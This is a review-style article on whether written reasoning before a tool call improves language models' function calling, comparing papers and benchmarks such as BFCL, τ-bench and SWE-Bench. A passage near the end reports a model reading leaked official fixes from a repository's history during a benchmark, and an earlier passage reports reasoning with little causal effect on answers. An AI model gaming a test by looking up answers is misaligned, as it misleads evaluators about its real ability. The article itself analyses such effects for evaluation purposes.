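The reasoning lengths fit this. Training with the correctness-only reward cut Qwen2.5-3B's average reasoning from 245 tokens to 143, and ToolRL cut it to 147. These two versions also had the lowest ACE. If the reasoning names the weather function but not the "City, State" format, the student has to work out the format itself.

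Reasoning length alone doesn't explain the scores, however. SFT produced the longest reasoning for both Qwen2.5-3B and Llama, yet its ACE was negative for both. Short reasoning also isn't necessarily a flaw. When Qian and colleagues added a reward for longer reasoning, overall BFCL accuracy fell from 52.98% to 48.89% for their Qwen2.5-3B model and by 13 points for Qwen2.5-1.5B, while it rose by less than one point for Llama3.2-3B. Some models may need only a few words of reasoning before a call, even if others need more.

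The evidence doesn't fully support the claim about simple rules. ACE measures what the student does with the text, and the experiment didn't examine how the tested model arrived at its tool call.

### Did the model need the text at all?

A model could also choose its call before it starts writing, so that its reasoning has no effect on the outcome. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) reports signs of this in Qwen2.5-3B, although on mathematical, logical and algorithmic tasks, not tool calls. The researchers cut the model's reasoning off at successive points, made it answer immediately, and measured how much the probability of its answer differed from the probability after the full reasoning. A score near zero means that the reasoning hardly affected the answer.

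After training with a reward only for correct answers, this score was lower on 19 of 40 tasks and below 0.1 on 18 of the 40. The researchers also trained the model to answer directly. Direct answering was about five points more accurate on tasks where the reasoning had little effect and was of little use to a second model. On the remaining tasks, training with reasoning made the model 18 points more accurate than training it to answer directly.

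*Correlation or Causation* (2025) found the opposite when it also trained Qwen2.5-3B with a reward for correct answers, this time on mathematics. Average accuracy rose from 0.59 to 0.62, and the answer depended on the reasoning in the intended way on four tasks, up from one. So training can make the same model rely on its reasoning more or less, probably depending on the tasks and how much reasoning they require.

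If the R2IF models' reasoning had no effect on their calls, the calls could be right even when the reasoning contained mistakes. A student that has learned to follow its prefix would repeat those mistakes, which would explain the negative ACE. Cheng and colleagues didn't test the models without their reasoning, so their results can't confirm or rule out this explanation.

### Could the student use it?

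Good reasoning can still be hard for another model to follow. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, gave two small models increasingly long portions of the reasoning of 12 larger ones, on mathematics, science and law-exam questions. They used only problems that all the larger models had solved, so wrong answers can't explain the results. Reasoning from the more accurate models tended to help the small models somewhat less (correlation −0.39). OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the 12 but ranked 11th in how much its reasoning helped.

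Qwen2.5-3B was weaker than the student in the R2IF experiments, so its results don't fit the explanation that a strong model may skip steps a weaker one needs to see. On non-live BFCL cases, ToolRL's score of −0.60 means the student's baseline was about 60% or more, while none of the Qwen2.5-3B versions got above 32%. Their reasoning often led to a wrong call even when they followed it themselves.

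Reasoning from a stronger model usually helps. On two of three benchmarks in *Reasoning that Travels*, weaker models that read a stronger model's complete reasoning came within half a percentage point of that model's accuracy. *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (2026) found that Qwen3-0.6B could benefit from partial reasoning by GPT-OSS-20B, a much larger model from a different family. The 59 negative scores out of 60 therefore look more like a result of pairing these particular models with this student than a general property of reasoning.

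A mismatch between model families could be part of the problem, since the student is a Llama model. *CoT-X* (2025) tested 64 pairs of models on Japanese medical licensing questions and found that reasoning transferred most reliably within a family. In the R2IF results, the Llama models scored higher than Qwen2.5-3B under all three kinds of reinforcement learning. But among the raw models, Llama scored lower (−0.20) than Qwen2.5-3B (−0.07), so the family can't be the main cause.

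### Did the prefix make the student refuse?

The scores across the splits suggest another explanation, which is that the prefix may lead the student to refuse requests. The lowest scores on cases that need a call often appear alongside the highest scores on irrelevance cases. Qwen2.5-3B with the correctness-only reward scored −0.74, −0.75 and +0.25 on the three parts of ACEBench. A student with a baseline of about 75% on every part would produce almost exactly these scores if it refused every request after reading the prefix.

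The raw Llama model's results also show that the student wasn't just copying the decisions of the model whose reasoning it read. Llama handled only 14% of ACEBench's irrelevance cases correctly, but its reasoning raised the student's success rate on them by 7 percentage points. The student's baseline there must have been at least 30%, because another model's reasoning lowered it by 30 points. So with Llama's reasoning, the student refused correctly at least 37% of the time.

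This remains a guess, because Cheng and colleagues don't break the student's failures down by type. When they chose the Llama student, they checked that it could make calls after a prefix, but they don't report the results by training method. Short or oddly formatted reasoning might have caused refusals more often.

The required format may also have lowered the tested models' accuracy. Raw Qwen2.5-7B got 55.50% of non-live cases right in the R2IF experiments but 86.46% in those of Zhang and colleagues, who used a looser prompt. In Qian and colleagues' experiments, the ToolRL reward raised Qwen2.5-3B from 42.52% to 81.58% on non-live cases, but in the R2IF setup it lowered the model from 30.50% to 28.00%. The training data and scoring details also differ, so the prompt may not explain all of these gaps. Still, the negative scores labelled "ToolRL" belong to a model that performed far worse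 than the published one.

A count of the student's wrong calls, refusals and unreadable outputs would go a long way towards separating a format problem from bad reasoning.

### Was there any room to improve?

The student's high baseline leaves little room for gains, which helps explain why positive scores are rare on ACEBench. It doesn't explain why the scores are so low. If a high baseline were the only problem, useful reasoning would score a little above zero and useless reasoning would score about zero.

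### What the effectiveness reward added

In the ablation study, the researchers removed one part of R2IF at a time to measure how much each contributed to accuracy on BFCL.

| Version | Llama3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Full R2IF | 72.21% | 72.14% |
| Without the parameter-level reward | 69.26% | 71.99% |
| Without the effectiveness reward | 68.35% | 71.84% |
| Without SFT first | 66.00% | 68.91% |

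Without the effectiveness reward, Llama lost accuracy mostly on live cases, where it fell from 56.23% to 48.60%. On ACEBench's single-turn cases, accuracy fell from 51% to 39.5%, although the full version's reasoning had an ACE of −0.66 there. The full version can have higher accuracy despite a negative ACE because GRPO compares the prefixes only with one another. Qwen2.5-7B's loss of 0.3 points on BFCL is too small to mean much. The paper reports one result for each version, so it is unclear how much the numbers would vary across repeated training runs.

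SFT mattered more than either reasoning reward. Without it, R2IF scored slightly below ToolRL for Llama, and below both ToolRL and the correctness-only reward for Qwen2.5-7B. If ToolRL and the correctness-only method started from raw models, as the paper's description suggests, part of R2IF's lead comes from the SFT examples that GPT-4o wrote.

The same could be true of its lead in ACE. Yu and colleagues studied eight tasks on which the reasoning had almost no influence on the answer after reinforcement learning. When they trained the model on just 64 examples of a stronger model's reasoning before reinforcement learning, the influence score ended at about 0.4 instead of 0.05, and a second model could interpret the reasoning much more easily without seeing the question. Rewarding these qualities directly also improved them, while accuracy stayed about the same. Either part of R2IF's training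 could therefore have made its reasoning more useful to the student.

R2IF is trained on the score used to evaluate it, which gives it an advantage. The ablation study reports only accuracy, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement in ACE score came from that training and how much came from SFT and the parameter-level reward. An ACE score for the version without the effectiveness reward would separate the two.

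## Limiting the number of reasoning tokens before a call

Cheng and colleagues never ran their models without reasoning. Qi ran three small instruction-following models with and without it, and also varied how much each model could write before its call. A few words of reasoning raised accuracy sharply, but a few hundred lowered two of the models' scores below what they got with no reasoning. The sizes of these effects are hard to trust because other researchers have measured much higher no-reasoning scores for two of the models.

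### Six budgets

The tasks are 200 requests from BFCL's "multiple" category, each with two to four functions to choose from. Each model attempted every task with budgets of 0, 32, 64, 128, 256 and 512 reasoning tokens. With a budget of 0, the model is prompted to write the call immediately. With the other budgets, the program cuts the reasoning off at the limit, even mid-sentence, and adds a line introducing the JSON function call, which the model then writes. The model always takes the most probable next token (greedy decoding), so each task has one outcome per budget.

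| Reasoning budget | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | Phi-3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44.0% | 40.5% | 29.5% |
| 32 | 64.0% | 82.5% | 86.0% |
| 64 | 58.0% | 78.5% | 83.5% |
| 128 | 51.5% | 36.0% | 74.5% |
| 256 | 25.0% | 18.0% | 66.5% |
| 512 | 22.5% | 14.0% | 57.5% |

All three models did best with 32 reasoning tokens. The larger Qwen model gained more than the smaller one and then fell faster, losing 46.5 points between 32 and 128 tokens. Phi-3-mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter Microsoft model, also declined after 32 tokens but stayed well above its no-reasoning score.

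The best budget may be even shorter. In a finer sweep on 100 tasks, the 1.5B model scored 68.0% with 8 tokens, 69.0% with 16 and 63.0% with 32. The paper also reports 71.5% for 16 tokens, from a run on all 200 tasks. Neither result establishes that 16 tokens are better than 32, because the six-point gap in the sweep is a net difference of six tasks, and Qi reports no paired test for the larger run.

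### Tasks rescued and tasks spoiled

For the 1.5B model, 32 tokens of reasoning turned 60 wrong calls into right ones and 20 right calls into wrong ones. The other 120 tasks didn't change. Together with the two accuracies (88 and 128 correct calls out of 200), these counts are enough to fill in the whole comparison:

| | Right with 32 tokens | Wrong with 32 tokens | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right without reasoning | 68 | 20 | 88 |
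| Wrong without reasoning | 60 | 52 | 112 |
| Total | 128 | 72 | 200 |

> reasoning effectiveness = (60 − 20) ÷ 200 = 20 percentage points

McNemar's test asks whether the 80 tasks that changed could have split this unevenly by chance. If the two conditions were equally good, a changed task would be as likely to go one way as the other, and we would expect about 40 in each direction. The test statistic is:

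> (60 − 20)² ÷ (60 + 20) = 1,600 ÷ 80 = 20

A value this large would occur by chance roughly once in 100,000 times, so the two conditions differ on these tasks. We can't tell from this test whether the reasoning or the change of prompt caused the difference.

Of the 128 calls the model got right after reasoning, it also got slightly more than half (68) right without reasoning. Reasoning also made the model get almost a quarter of the calls wrong that it had gotten right without it.

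Someone who knew in advance which tasks needed reasoning could have reached 148 correct calls, or 74%. Qi tried to predict which tasks these were from how evenly the model spread its probability over the available functions before it reasoned. The model was somewhat more certain on the tasks that reasoning corrected than on those it made wrong, but the difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.092). No rule based on this measure beat always using 32 reasoning tokens.

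### Choosing a function and filling in its arguments

The errors of the 1.5B model show where the gain came from. These are percentages of all 200 tasks:

| Budget | Correct | Wrong arguments | Wrong function on offer | Function not on offer | No readable call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44.0 | 19.5 | 30.5 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 32 | 64.0 | 32.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 0.0 |
| 128 | 51.5 | 29.0 | 10.5 | 8.5 | 0.5 |
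| 256 | 25.0 | 27.5 | 28.0 | 18.0 | 1.5 |

A correct call needs the right function and then the right arguments, so accuracy is the product of two rates:

> accuracy = (share of tasks with the right function) × (share of those with the right arguments)
>
> no reasoning: 63.5% × 69% = 44%
>
> 32 tokens: 96% × 67% = 64%
>
> 256 tokens: 52.5% × 48% = 25%

The whole improvement at 32 tokens came from choosing the right function more often. In one example, the model wrote that it could use Heron's formula to get the area of a triangle from its three sides, and then called the function with "heron" in its name. The model got no better at filling in arguments. Wrong-argument errors rose from 19.5% to 32.0% of tasks, although Qi writes that they fell. Some of that rise is expected, because a model that picks the right function more often has more chances to get the arguments wrong.

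Choosing the function is a different benefit from working out the "City, State" format in the San Francisco example, and 32 tokens may be too few to work out a format. If brief reasoning only helps choose the function, it should help very little when only one function is available.

### Writing the function name first

Qi then designed a template that makes the choice of function explicit. The prompt ends with "Function:", so the model has to begin with a function name. It then lists the main arguments, all within 30 tokens, and writes the JSON call as before. With the template, the 1.5B model scored 64.0% and the 7B model scored 83.0%, almost exactly the same as with 32 tokens of free reasoning. Neither model called a function that wasn't available.

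The template also eliminated wrong choices among the functions on offer. The 1.5B model chose wrongly on 30.5% of tasks when it had to write JSON immediately, and on none when it could first give the function's name in plain text. This is surprising because the model still writes the name first, without reasoning, much as it does in a direct JSON call. Lack of deliberation therefore can't explain most of those errors. Qi calls the template structured reasoning, but it could equally be a better way to ask for a direct call.

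### Forcing the model to use a function on offer

Software can also restrict the function name directly, a form of constrained decoding. In Qi's version, the model reasons freely up to its token limit. A program then computes the probability the model assigns to each available function name, inserts the most probable one into the JSON, and lets the model write the arguments.

| Budget | 1.5B, free | 1.5B, constrained | 7B, free | 7B, constrained |
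|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44.0% | 47.5% | 40.5% | 58.5% |
| 32 | 64.0% | 62.5% | 82.5% | 63.5% |
| 256 | 25.0% | 58.0% | 18.0% | 33.5% |

Without any reasoning, restricting the name raised the 7B model from 40.5% to 58.5%. So this constraint alone gave 18 of the 42 points that the model seemed to gain from 32 tokens of reasoning. With the constraint, 32 tokens of reasoning added only five points, and the confidence intervals overlap.

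With 32 tokens, however, the constraint made the 7B model much worse. The model always chose the right function, and every failure was in the arguments. In the published examples, it follows the inserted name with malformed text or starts an invented message from a human. Qi attributes this to the model handling an inserted name differently from one it generated itself. But a language model computes the same result from the same tokens, whoever wrote them, so the inserted text probably differed in some detail from what the model would have generated, such as how it was split into tokens. Qi concludes that structured reasoning works better than a constraint on the output. The comparison is weak evidence for that, because this particular constraint seems to have interfered with writing the arguments.

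The constrained run at 256 tokens also casts doubt on Qi's explanation that long reasoning fails because it misdirects the model towards the wrong function. The unconstrained 1.5B model chose a wrong or non-existent function on 46% of tasks. When restricted to the available functions after the same amount of reasoning, it chose the right one every time. If the reasoning had led the model to favour another available function, that function should have had the highest probability.

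### Higher scores without reasoning

Other researchers have tested the same two Qwen models on the same BFCL category. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Try, Check and Retry*, got 84.0% from the 1.5B model and 94.5% from the 7B model, also with greedy decoding. *ToLeaP* (2025) also gives 94.5% for the 7B model.

| Model | Qi, no reasoning | Qi, best budget | Chen and colleagues, direct call |
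|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 44.0% | 71.5% | 84.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.5% | 84.5% | 94.5% |

Both models scored higher with a direct call in Chen and colleagues' setup than with any amount of reasoning in Qi's. Those direct-call baselines were too high for gains of 20 and 42 points to be possible.

*Try, Check and Retry* asks for calls in a Python-like notation, whereas Qi asks for JSON. The two papers' scoring programs may also treat arguments differently, which could explain why Qi's models so often fail on arguments even after choosing the right function.

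The way a researcher asks for a call can greatly change a small model's score. In *Small Reasoning Models are Instruction Followers in Function Calling*, Taheri, Naaman and colleagues (2026) tested Microsoft's Phi-4 Mini on this category too. It scored 0.0% with its built-in tool-calling format and 76.5% with a prompt that treats the call as an ordinary reply. That prompt also tells the model to copy the format of any example values in the function's description, so that it writes "Paris, France" instead of "Paris".

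Qi's control experiment shows that the scores depend heavily on the prompt. Repeating the JSON instructions just before the call raised accuracy at 32 tokens from 63% to 75% on 100 tasks, a gain more than half as large as the effect of reasoning. The most cautious interpretation is that a little text before the call compensated for a poor direct prompt. With a better one, reasoning would probably help much less.

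### Why long budgets did so badly

The low baseline can't explain why accuracy fell as the budget grew from 32 to 512 tokens, because the prompt stayed almost the same. Qi considered whether the JSON instructions had stopped influencing the models' output. Repeating the instructions at 256 tokens lowered accuracy from 22% to 15%, so their loss of influence is unlikely to be the main cause.

The Qwen models also never stopped reasoning on their own. They used every token of every budget on every task, including all 512 for choices that needed only one sentence of reasoning. Phi-3-mini stopped early on 68% of tasks at the 256-token budget, and its accuracy held up much better. Qi argues that the Qwen models had no natural stopping point to be pushed past, and that their reasoning really did get worse.

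But a model can finish the task and still keep writing. On 46% of tasks, the 7B model had already started a JSON call within the first 32 tokens of its reasoning, so it had to fill the rest of a longer budget with something else. On one weather request, the 1.5B model chose the right function after 32 tokens, but after 256 it called a function named "photosynthesis.process". It may have finished the weather task, made up a new exercise about plants, and then answered that one, but checking this guess would take full transcripts. Qi stored only the first 300 characters of the 7B model's longer outputs, so nobody can classify its errors at those budgets.

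### Models trained to reason

Qi acknowledges that none of the three models had special training in long reasoning. Two other papers come close to filling this gap by testing models with that training on the same category, with and without thinking. Taheri and colleagues switched the thinking mode of Qwen3 models on and off. In *ThinkBrake*, Song, Oh and colleagues (2025) removed the reasoning by closing the model's thinking block as soon as it opened.

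| Model | Tested by | Without thinking | With thinking | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | Taheri and colleagues | 68.0% | 89.5% | +21.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Taheri and colleagues | 78.5% | 81.0% | +2.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | Taheri and colleagues | 95.5% | 97.5% | +2.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | Taheri and colleagues | 96.0% | 97.5% | +1.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | Song and colleagues | 89.5% | 92.0% | +2.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | Song and colleagues | 87.5% | 93.0% | +5.5 |
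| Qwen3-32B | Song and colleagues | 87.5% | 90.0% | +2.5 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | Song and colleagues | 72.5% | 88.0% | +15.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | Song and colleagues | 23.5% | 61.0% | +37.5 |

The models in the *ThinkBrake* experiments averaged between 725 and 1,480 tokens of reasoning, far more than Qi's longest budget, and most of them still got about 90% of the calls right. Long reasoning therefore doesn't ruin tool calls in general. The collapse seems to happen when a model isn't trained to reason at length and doesn't stop when it should.

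Most of the gains are small. A two-point gain on 200 tasks is a difference of four tasks, and neither paper gives paired counts for these comparisons. The three large gains are in the models with the lowest scores without thinking. Two of those models, Phi-4-Reasoning and DeepSeek-R1-7B, were trained on examples that contain reasoning. An empty thinking block differs from those examples, so the two models' low scores may be a poor measure of how hard the tasks are.

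Reasoning doesn't help in every category either. On tasks that offered several functions and needed several calls, removing reasoning raised Qwen3-14B's score from 83.5% to 87.0% and Qwen3-32B's from 85.0% to 88.0%. Taheri and colleagues found that reasoning lowered Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy from 87.2% to 80.1% on tasks with one function and one call.

### Stopping when the model is ready

A fixed budget cuts off reasoning at the same length for every task. Ideally, the model would stop as soon as it could make the right call. Song and colleagues estimated the potential gain by forcing a Qwen3-4B model to answer after each sentence of its reasoning and picking the best stopping point in hindsight. On BFCL, this cut the error rate to 5% and the amount of reasoning by 89%. In one case, the user asked for the area and perimeter of a circle and the circumference of another circle of the same size.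 The model could have made the right calls partway through, but it kept reasoning about what "perimeter" meant and made the wrong ones.

These figures are an upper limit, because picking the best stopping point requires the answer key. Reasoning with dozens of sentences also gives the model dozens of attempts, and some will be right by luck.

Their practical method, ThinkBrake, has to decide without the answer. At the end of each sentence, it compares the most probable way of continuing with the marker that ends the thinking block:

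> stop if log(probability of the best continuation ÷ probability of the end marker) ≤ threshold

For the Qwen3 models, the threshold is 0.1, so reasoning stops once continuing is at most about 1.1 times as probable as stopping. On the "multiple" category, stopping this way saved 4% to 12% of reasoning tokens and changed accuracy by no more than one point for five of the six models. DeepSeek-R1-7B's accuracy fell from 61.0% to 50.5%. The savings are far below 89%, which suggests that the relative probability of stopping is a poor guide to when a model first has the right call.

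*GLOBE* (Peng, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses two other signals. Early in the reasoning, when the model writes a word such as "Wait" or is close to ending its thinking, the program prompts it for a short trial answer and accepts the answer if the model gives its tokens an average probability above 0.9. Later, the program checks for repetitive reasoning. It represents each passage as a point, with passages of similar meaning close together, and stops the model when the path through these points keeps turning back without getting far from where it started.

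They tested this on 2,251 live BFCL cases, including some where the right action is to call nothing:

| Method | Qwen3.6-35B accuracy | Output tokens | Gemma-4-12B accuracy | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No thinking | 77.9% | 103 | 77.1% | 51 |
| Full thinking | 81.3% | 962 | 77.6% | 601 |
| ThinkBrake | 79.6% | 789 | 76.7% | 386 |
| GLOBE | 80.0% | 371 | 81.1% | 306 |

Full thinking added 3.4 points for the Qwen model and only 0.5 for Gemma, at roughly ten times the length. GLOBE kept most of Qwen's gain with well under half the tokens, although Peng and colleagues chose its settings using these same Qwen results. Gemma did better with GLOBE than with full thinking, but its accuracy fell to between 75.5% and 77.0% when the researchers removed any one part of the method, so this gain may be fragile.

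They also found that early stopping got 4.17% of the calls wrong that full thinking had got right, and corrected 9.56% of those that full thinking had got wrong. These percentages are shares of groups of different sizes. If full thinking gets 81.3% of the 2,251 cases right, the first group has about 1,830 calls and the second only about 420. Early stopping would then get about 76 more calls wrong and correct about 40, a net loss of 1.6 percentage points.

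## Turning thinking on and off in multi-step agents

The tests in the previous section end after one response. An agent works on a task over many calls and reads each result before choosing the next call, so reasoning has more chances to help or hurt. Researchers usually study this by running the same agent with a thinking feature on and off. Most models do somewhat better with thinking on. But switching it off can also change how much a model writes in its visible replies, how many calls it makes and how soon it gives up, so the difference in success is only a rough measure of what the reasoning text contributes.

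### The "think" tool

In 2025, Anthropic gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a tool called "think", which only provides a place to write, for example about whether Claude has all the information it needs. Calling the tool changes nothing outside the conversation. Claude can use it partway through a task, after seeing the results of earlier calls, whereas extended thinking, Anthropic's name for Claude's thinking mode, comes before Claude starts its response.

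Anthropic tested the tool on τ-bench, in which a model plays a customer service agent for an airline or a shop. The model talks to a simulated customer, reads and changes database records through tool calls, and has to follow a written policy throughout. The main score is pass^k, the probability that k separate attempts at a task all succeed, averaged over the tasks. If pᵢ is the agent's success rate on task i and there are N tasks:

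> pass^k = (p₁^k + p₂^k + … + p_N^k) ÷ N

With k = 1, pass^k is ordinary accuracy. The more common pass@k counts a task as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeds, so it rises with k while pass^k falls. Suppose a consistent agent always solves half of the tasks and never solves the rest, while an erratic agent has a 50% chance of solving each task on each attempt. Both have a pass^1 of 0.5, but the consistent agent's pass^5 is still 0.5 and the erratic agent's is about 0.03.

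On the retail tasks, the tool alone raised pass^1 from 0.783 to 0.812. On the airline tasks, where the policy is harder to follow, Anthropic also wrote a tailored prompt with examples of how to reason about customers' requests. The tool and this prompt together raised pass^1 from 0.370 to 0.570, and the improvement persisted through pass^5.

| Airline tasks, pass^1 | Standard prompt | Tailored prompt |
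|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 0.370 | no result |
| With the tool | above 0.370, below 0.570 | 0.570 |

No run used the tailored prompt without the tool, so we can't divide the 20-point gain between the prompt and the thinking. The prompt's examples of how to reason about a request can also remind the model which parts of the policy to check, which could help even if the model never wrote down a thought. Extended thinking did about as well on these tasks as the tool with the standard prompt. Both scored clearly below the 0.570 reached with the tool and the tailored prompt, so a good part of the gain appeared only once the prompt had changed. The retail comparison doesn't have this problem, but the gain there was only 2.9 points.

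Two other tests better isolate the effect of a thinking tool. On SWE-bench, where models fix real software bugs, Anthropic compared 30 samples that used a version of the tool with 144 that didn't, and found an average improvement of 1.6%, which is small but too consistent to be chance. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) describes a group of agents that solve grid puzzles. Removing one agent's "think" scratchpad lowered the share of puzzles solved within two attempts from 57.50% to 51.75% and cut the cost by 32%. Even this test doesn't show whether the scratchpad helped because the model wrote more or because it had a private space to write in.

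Anthropic found no improvement from the tool on tasks that needed only a single call or several parallel ones, though it published no figures for this. If the same is true of other models, the single-turn BFCL tasks that Cheng and colleagues and Qi used are among those where reasoning helps least. Anthropic originally recommended the tool for long chains of calls and for tasks with detailed policies. It has since added a note that extended thinking has improved and is now the better choice in most cases.

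### Tasks with many rules

Ye and colleagues compared thinking and non-thinking modes on 200 questions that a model must answer using only the results of its tool calls. The questions have an average of seven types of rule each. A rule might limit the total number of calls, require two tools to run together, or set the length of the final answer. A program checks every step and alerts the model when it breaks a rule.

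The solve rate counts a question if the model answers it fully and ends up satisfying every rule, even after corrections. The perfect solve rate counts it only if the model never broke a rule. These are averages over three runs, in percent:

| Model | Solve rate, off | Solve rate, on | Perfect, off | Perfect, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 20.33 | 24.50 | 16.00 | 18.17 |
| GPT-5.1 | 18.17 | 22.83 | 14.17 | 16.50 |
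| Seed-2.0-Pro | 18.17 | 20.33 | 10.00 | 14.83 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 21.33 | 24.83 | 7.00 | 10.67 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 17.00 | 18.00 | 6.50 | 9.00 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 19.00 | 19.33 | 10.17 | 10.50 |
| OpenAI o3 | 11.50 | 11.83 | 8.00 | 8.17 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.50 | 34.17 | 15.50 | 14.83 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 22.67 | 21.33 | 10.67 | 7.67 |

Thinking raised the perfect solve rate by at least two points for five of the nine models. Ye and colleagues describe Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5 as exceptions that did worse with thinking. But Opus's drop was about one question in 200, no more than its scores varied between runs, so thinking had no measurable effect on it. Kimi lost three points, which is harder to attribute to chance.

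The o3 result may not compare thinking with no thinking. OpenAI built o3 to reason before every answer, and Ye and colleagues write only that they toggled between the modes. If the "off" setting just shortened o3's reasoning, we would expect two nearly equal scores, which is what they got.

The researchers attribute the two exceptions to overthinking and give an example for each model. Opus had to find out what type of vehicle the European Parliament had voted to ban from sale. In both modes, its first call left out the vehicle type and returned nothing. With thinking off, Opus then added "combustion engine", kept the other arguments and got the answer. With thinking on, it added the vehicle type but also changed the subject from "vehicle sales" to "emissions". It later restored the subject but changed the action from "ban" to "approval".

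Kimi had to find where Palestinians and Israeli police had clashed on a certain date. With thinking off, it searched for "Israel" and then "Palestine", and the tool returned the Al-Aqsa Mosque. With thinking on, it reasoned that Jerusalem was a likely place, then tried the West Bank, and ran out of calls. The mosque is in Jerusalem, but the tool didn't list the event under that name.

Seed-2.0-Pro gained the most from thinking, but it failed in a similar way. The program returned an instruction to call a particular tool in parallel with one of two named tools. The model's reasoning treated an earlier call as already meeting this requirement, so it called the tool alone and got the same error again. These selected cases show how thinking can hurt, but they can't be used to estimate how often it does.

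Thinking also changed which rules the models broke. With thinking on, GPT-5.1 kept to limits on particular tools more often, but it also exceeded the limit on total calls more often. Ye and colleagues suggest that it planned its use of individual tools more carefully but also explored more. The extra exploration might have helped an agent with no limit on its calls.

### Searching a large collection of tools

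*ToolSearcher* (Dai, Song and colleagues, 2026) found worse results with thinking on when models had to choose tools from a collection too large to fit in a prompt. The model gets a request and a search engine that covers about 16,000 tools. Each search returns five tool descriptions, and after at most eight turns the model has to list the tools it would use. For example, a family planning a diving holiday in Thailand needs one tool that finds dive sites and another that finds accommodation.

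The test set has 765 requests. F1 combines the share of chosen tools that are correct with the share of correct tools that the model chose. An exact match requires the whole list to be right.

| Model | F1, thinking off | F1, thinking on | Exact match, off | Exact match, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.443 | 0.392 | 18.2% | 16.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.423 | 0.388 | 17.8% | 15.2% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.461 | 0.268 | 24.7% | 12.6% |

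The two Qwen3 models lost only 16 and 20 exact matches, which could be due to chance. Qwen3.6-27B lost more than 90. Dai and colleagues suggest that untrained reasoning may widen the search unnecessarily or pull it away from the function the user needs. Results also got worse when they trained smaller models to write a plan before every search. F1 fell from 0.513 to 0.462 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.531 to 0.496 for Qwen3-4B, and the plans often just paraphrased the request.

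Qwen3.6-27B's result may have a more mundane explanation, a fault in the software running the model. *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026) tested this model on extracting facts from technical datasheets. With reasoning on, the model sometimes planned its final call inside the thinking block and then ended its turn without making the call, which produced errors in 23% of runs. This happened because of how the software handled the thinking block together with tool calls. With reasoning off, one run still failed, for a different reason. Dai and colleagues don't report how often the model stopped without making a search or giving a list, so we can't tell whether the same fault lowered its F1 in their tests.

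### Newer models with several levels of effort

Many developers have replaced the on/off switch with levels of "effort", and recent studies mostly compare those levels. *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests Kimi-K3 at four settings on customer service, software and general tool-use tasks. The success rate improved slightly from no reasoning to low effort, then rose from 69.7% at low to 78.4% at high, with no further gain at the maximum setting.

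The benefit varies between models. In *CLASHarness* (2026), which tests agents that operate a computer, raising reasoning effort from low to high significantly improved five of ten models and left four unchanged. The tenth, Gemini 3.5 Flash, saw its score fall from 13.5% to 3.0%. It got stuck in repetitive reasoning and reached the 20-step limit in 91.9% of the rounds it failed.

In *ScrambleToolBench* (2026), the average number of tasks Gemini 3.1 Pro solved out of five rose from 3.40 to 5 as its effort increased, and from 1.25 to 4.90 in a harder version. At low effort, it quit early in every episode it failed. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from persistence, and an instruction to keep trying might have had some of the same effect.

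Some tasks are too easy to show any benefit. In *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), Claude Opus 5 got full marks on two software tasks at all five effort levels.

*What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed comparison, testing eight models with the tasks, prompts and surrounding software held fixed. Models usually solved more tasks at a higher effort setting but failed some they had solved at a lower one. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, raising GPT-5.6-sol's effort from high to extra high led it to solve five more tasks but fail eight it had previously solved, so its total fell from 76 to 73 out of 89. The researchers ran each agentic task only once per setting. When they repeated a different benchmark four times, such reversals occurred about as often as chance would produce, so the reversals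 aren't evidence that more effort made those particular tasks harder.

Sun and colleagues also found a gain that had little to do with better reasoning. On SWE-Bench Pro, another set of software tasks, the project's history could contain the official fix. GPT-5.6-sol read that fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and on 75.0% at extra high. When they removed the history and restricted internet access, the model's success rate at extra high fell from 77.3% to 59.1%. Someone who saw only the original scores could easily have mistaken looked-up answers for better reasoning.

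### Reasoning that moves elsewhere

A model with thinking switched off can still reason in its visible text. The prompts that Ye and colleagues used instruct the model to write a "thought" section before each action and a "reflection" after each result, whether thinking is on or off. A model that followed these instructions would write out its reasoning in both conditions, so the comparison would measure only what the thinking mode adds to this written reasoning.

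Zeng and colleagues found that Kimi-K3 wrote about 12 times as many tokens in its replies and tool calls with reasoning off as it did at low effort. They measured this on SWE-bench Verified and the retail tasks of τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench. Some of the extra text probably replaced the missing reasoning. It is also unclear how completely they switched reasoning off, because Sun and colleagues write that Kimi-K3 has no "none" setting.

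An agent can also make up for missing reasoning by taking more steps. On tasks that GPT-5.6-luna solved at every setting, it averaged 21.5 model calls with no reasoning and 5.4 at low effort. Because each call processes the growing history again, the runs without reasoning cost 4.58 times as much as the low-effort runs. Success rates don't show this difference, because the comparison includes only tasks solved at every setting.

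Zeng and colleagues also let Kimi-K3 reason, deleted some or all of the reasoning, and had the model write its reply and tool call from what was left.

| Reasoning deleted | SWE-bench Verified | MCP-Atlas |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.0% | 65.0% |
| Repetition and padding only (41% and 46% of the text) | 89.5% | 62.3% |
| All | 73.0% | 56.0% |

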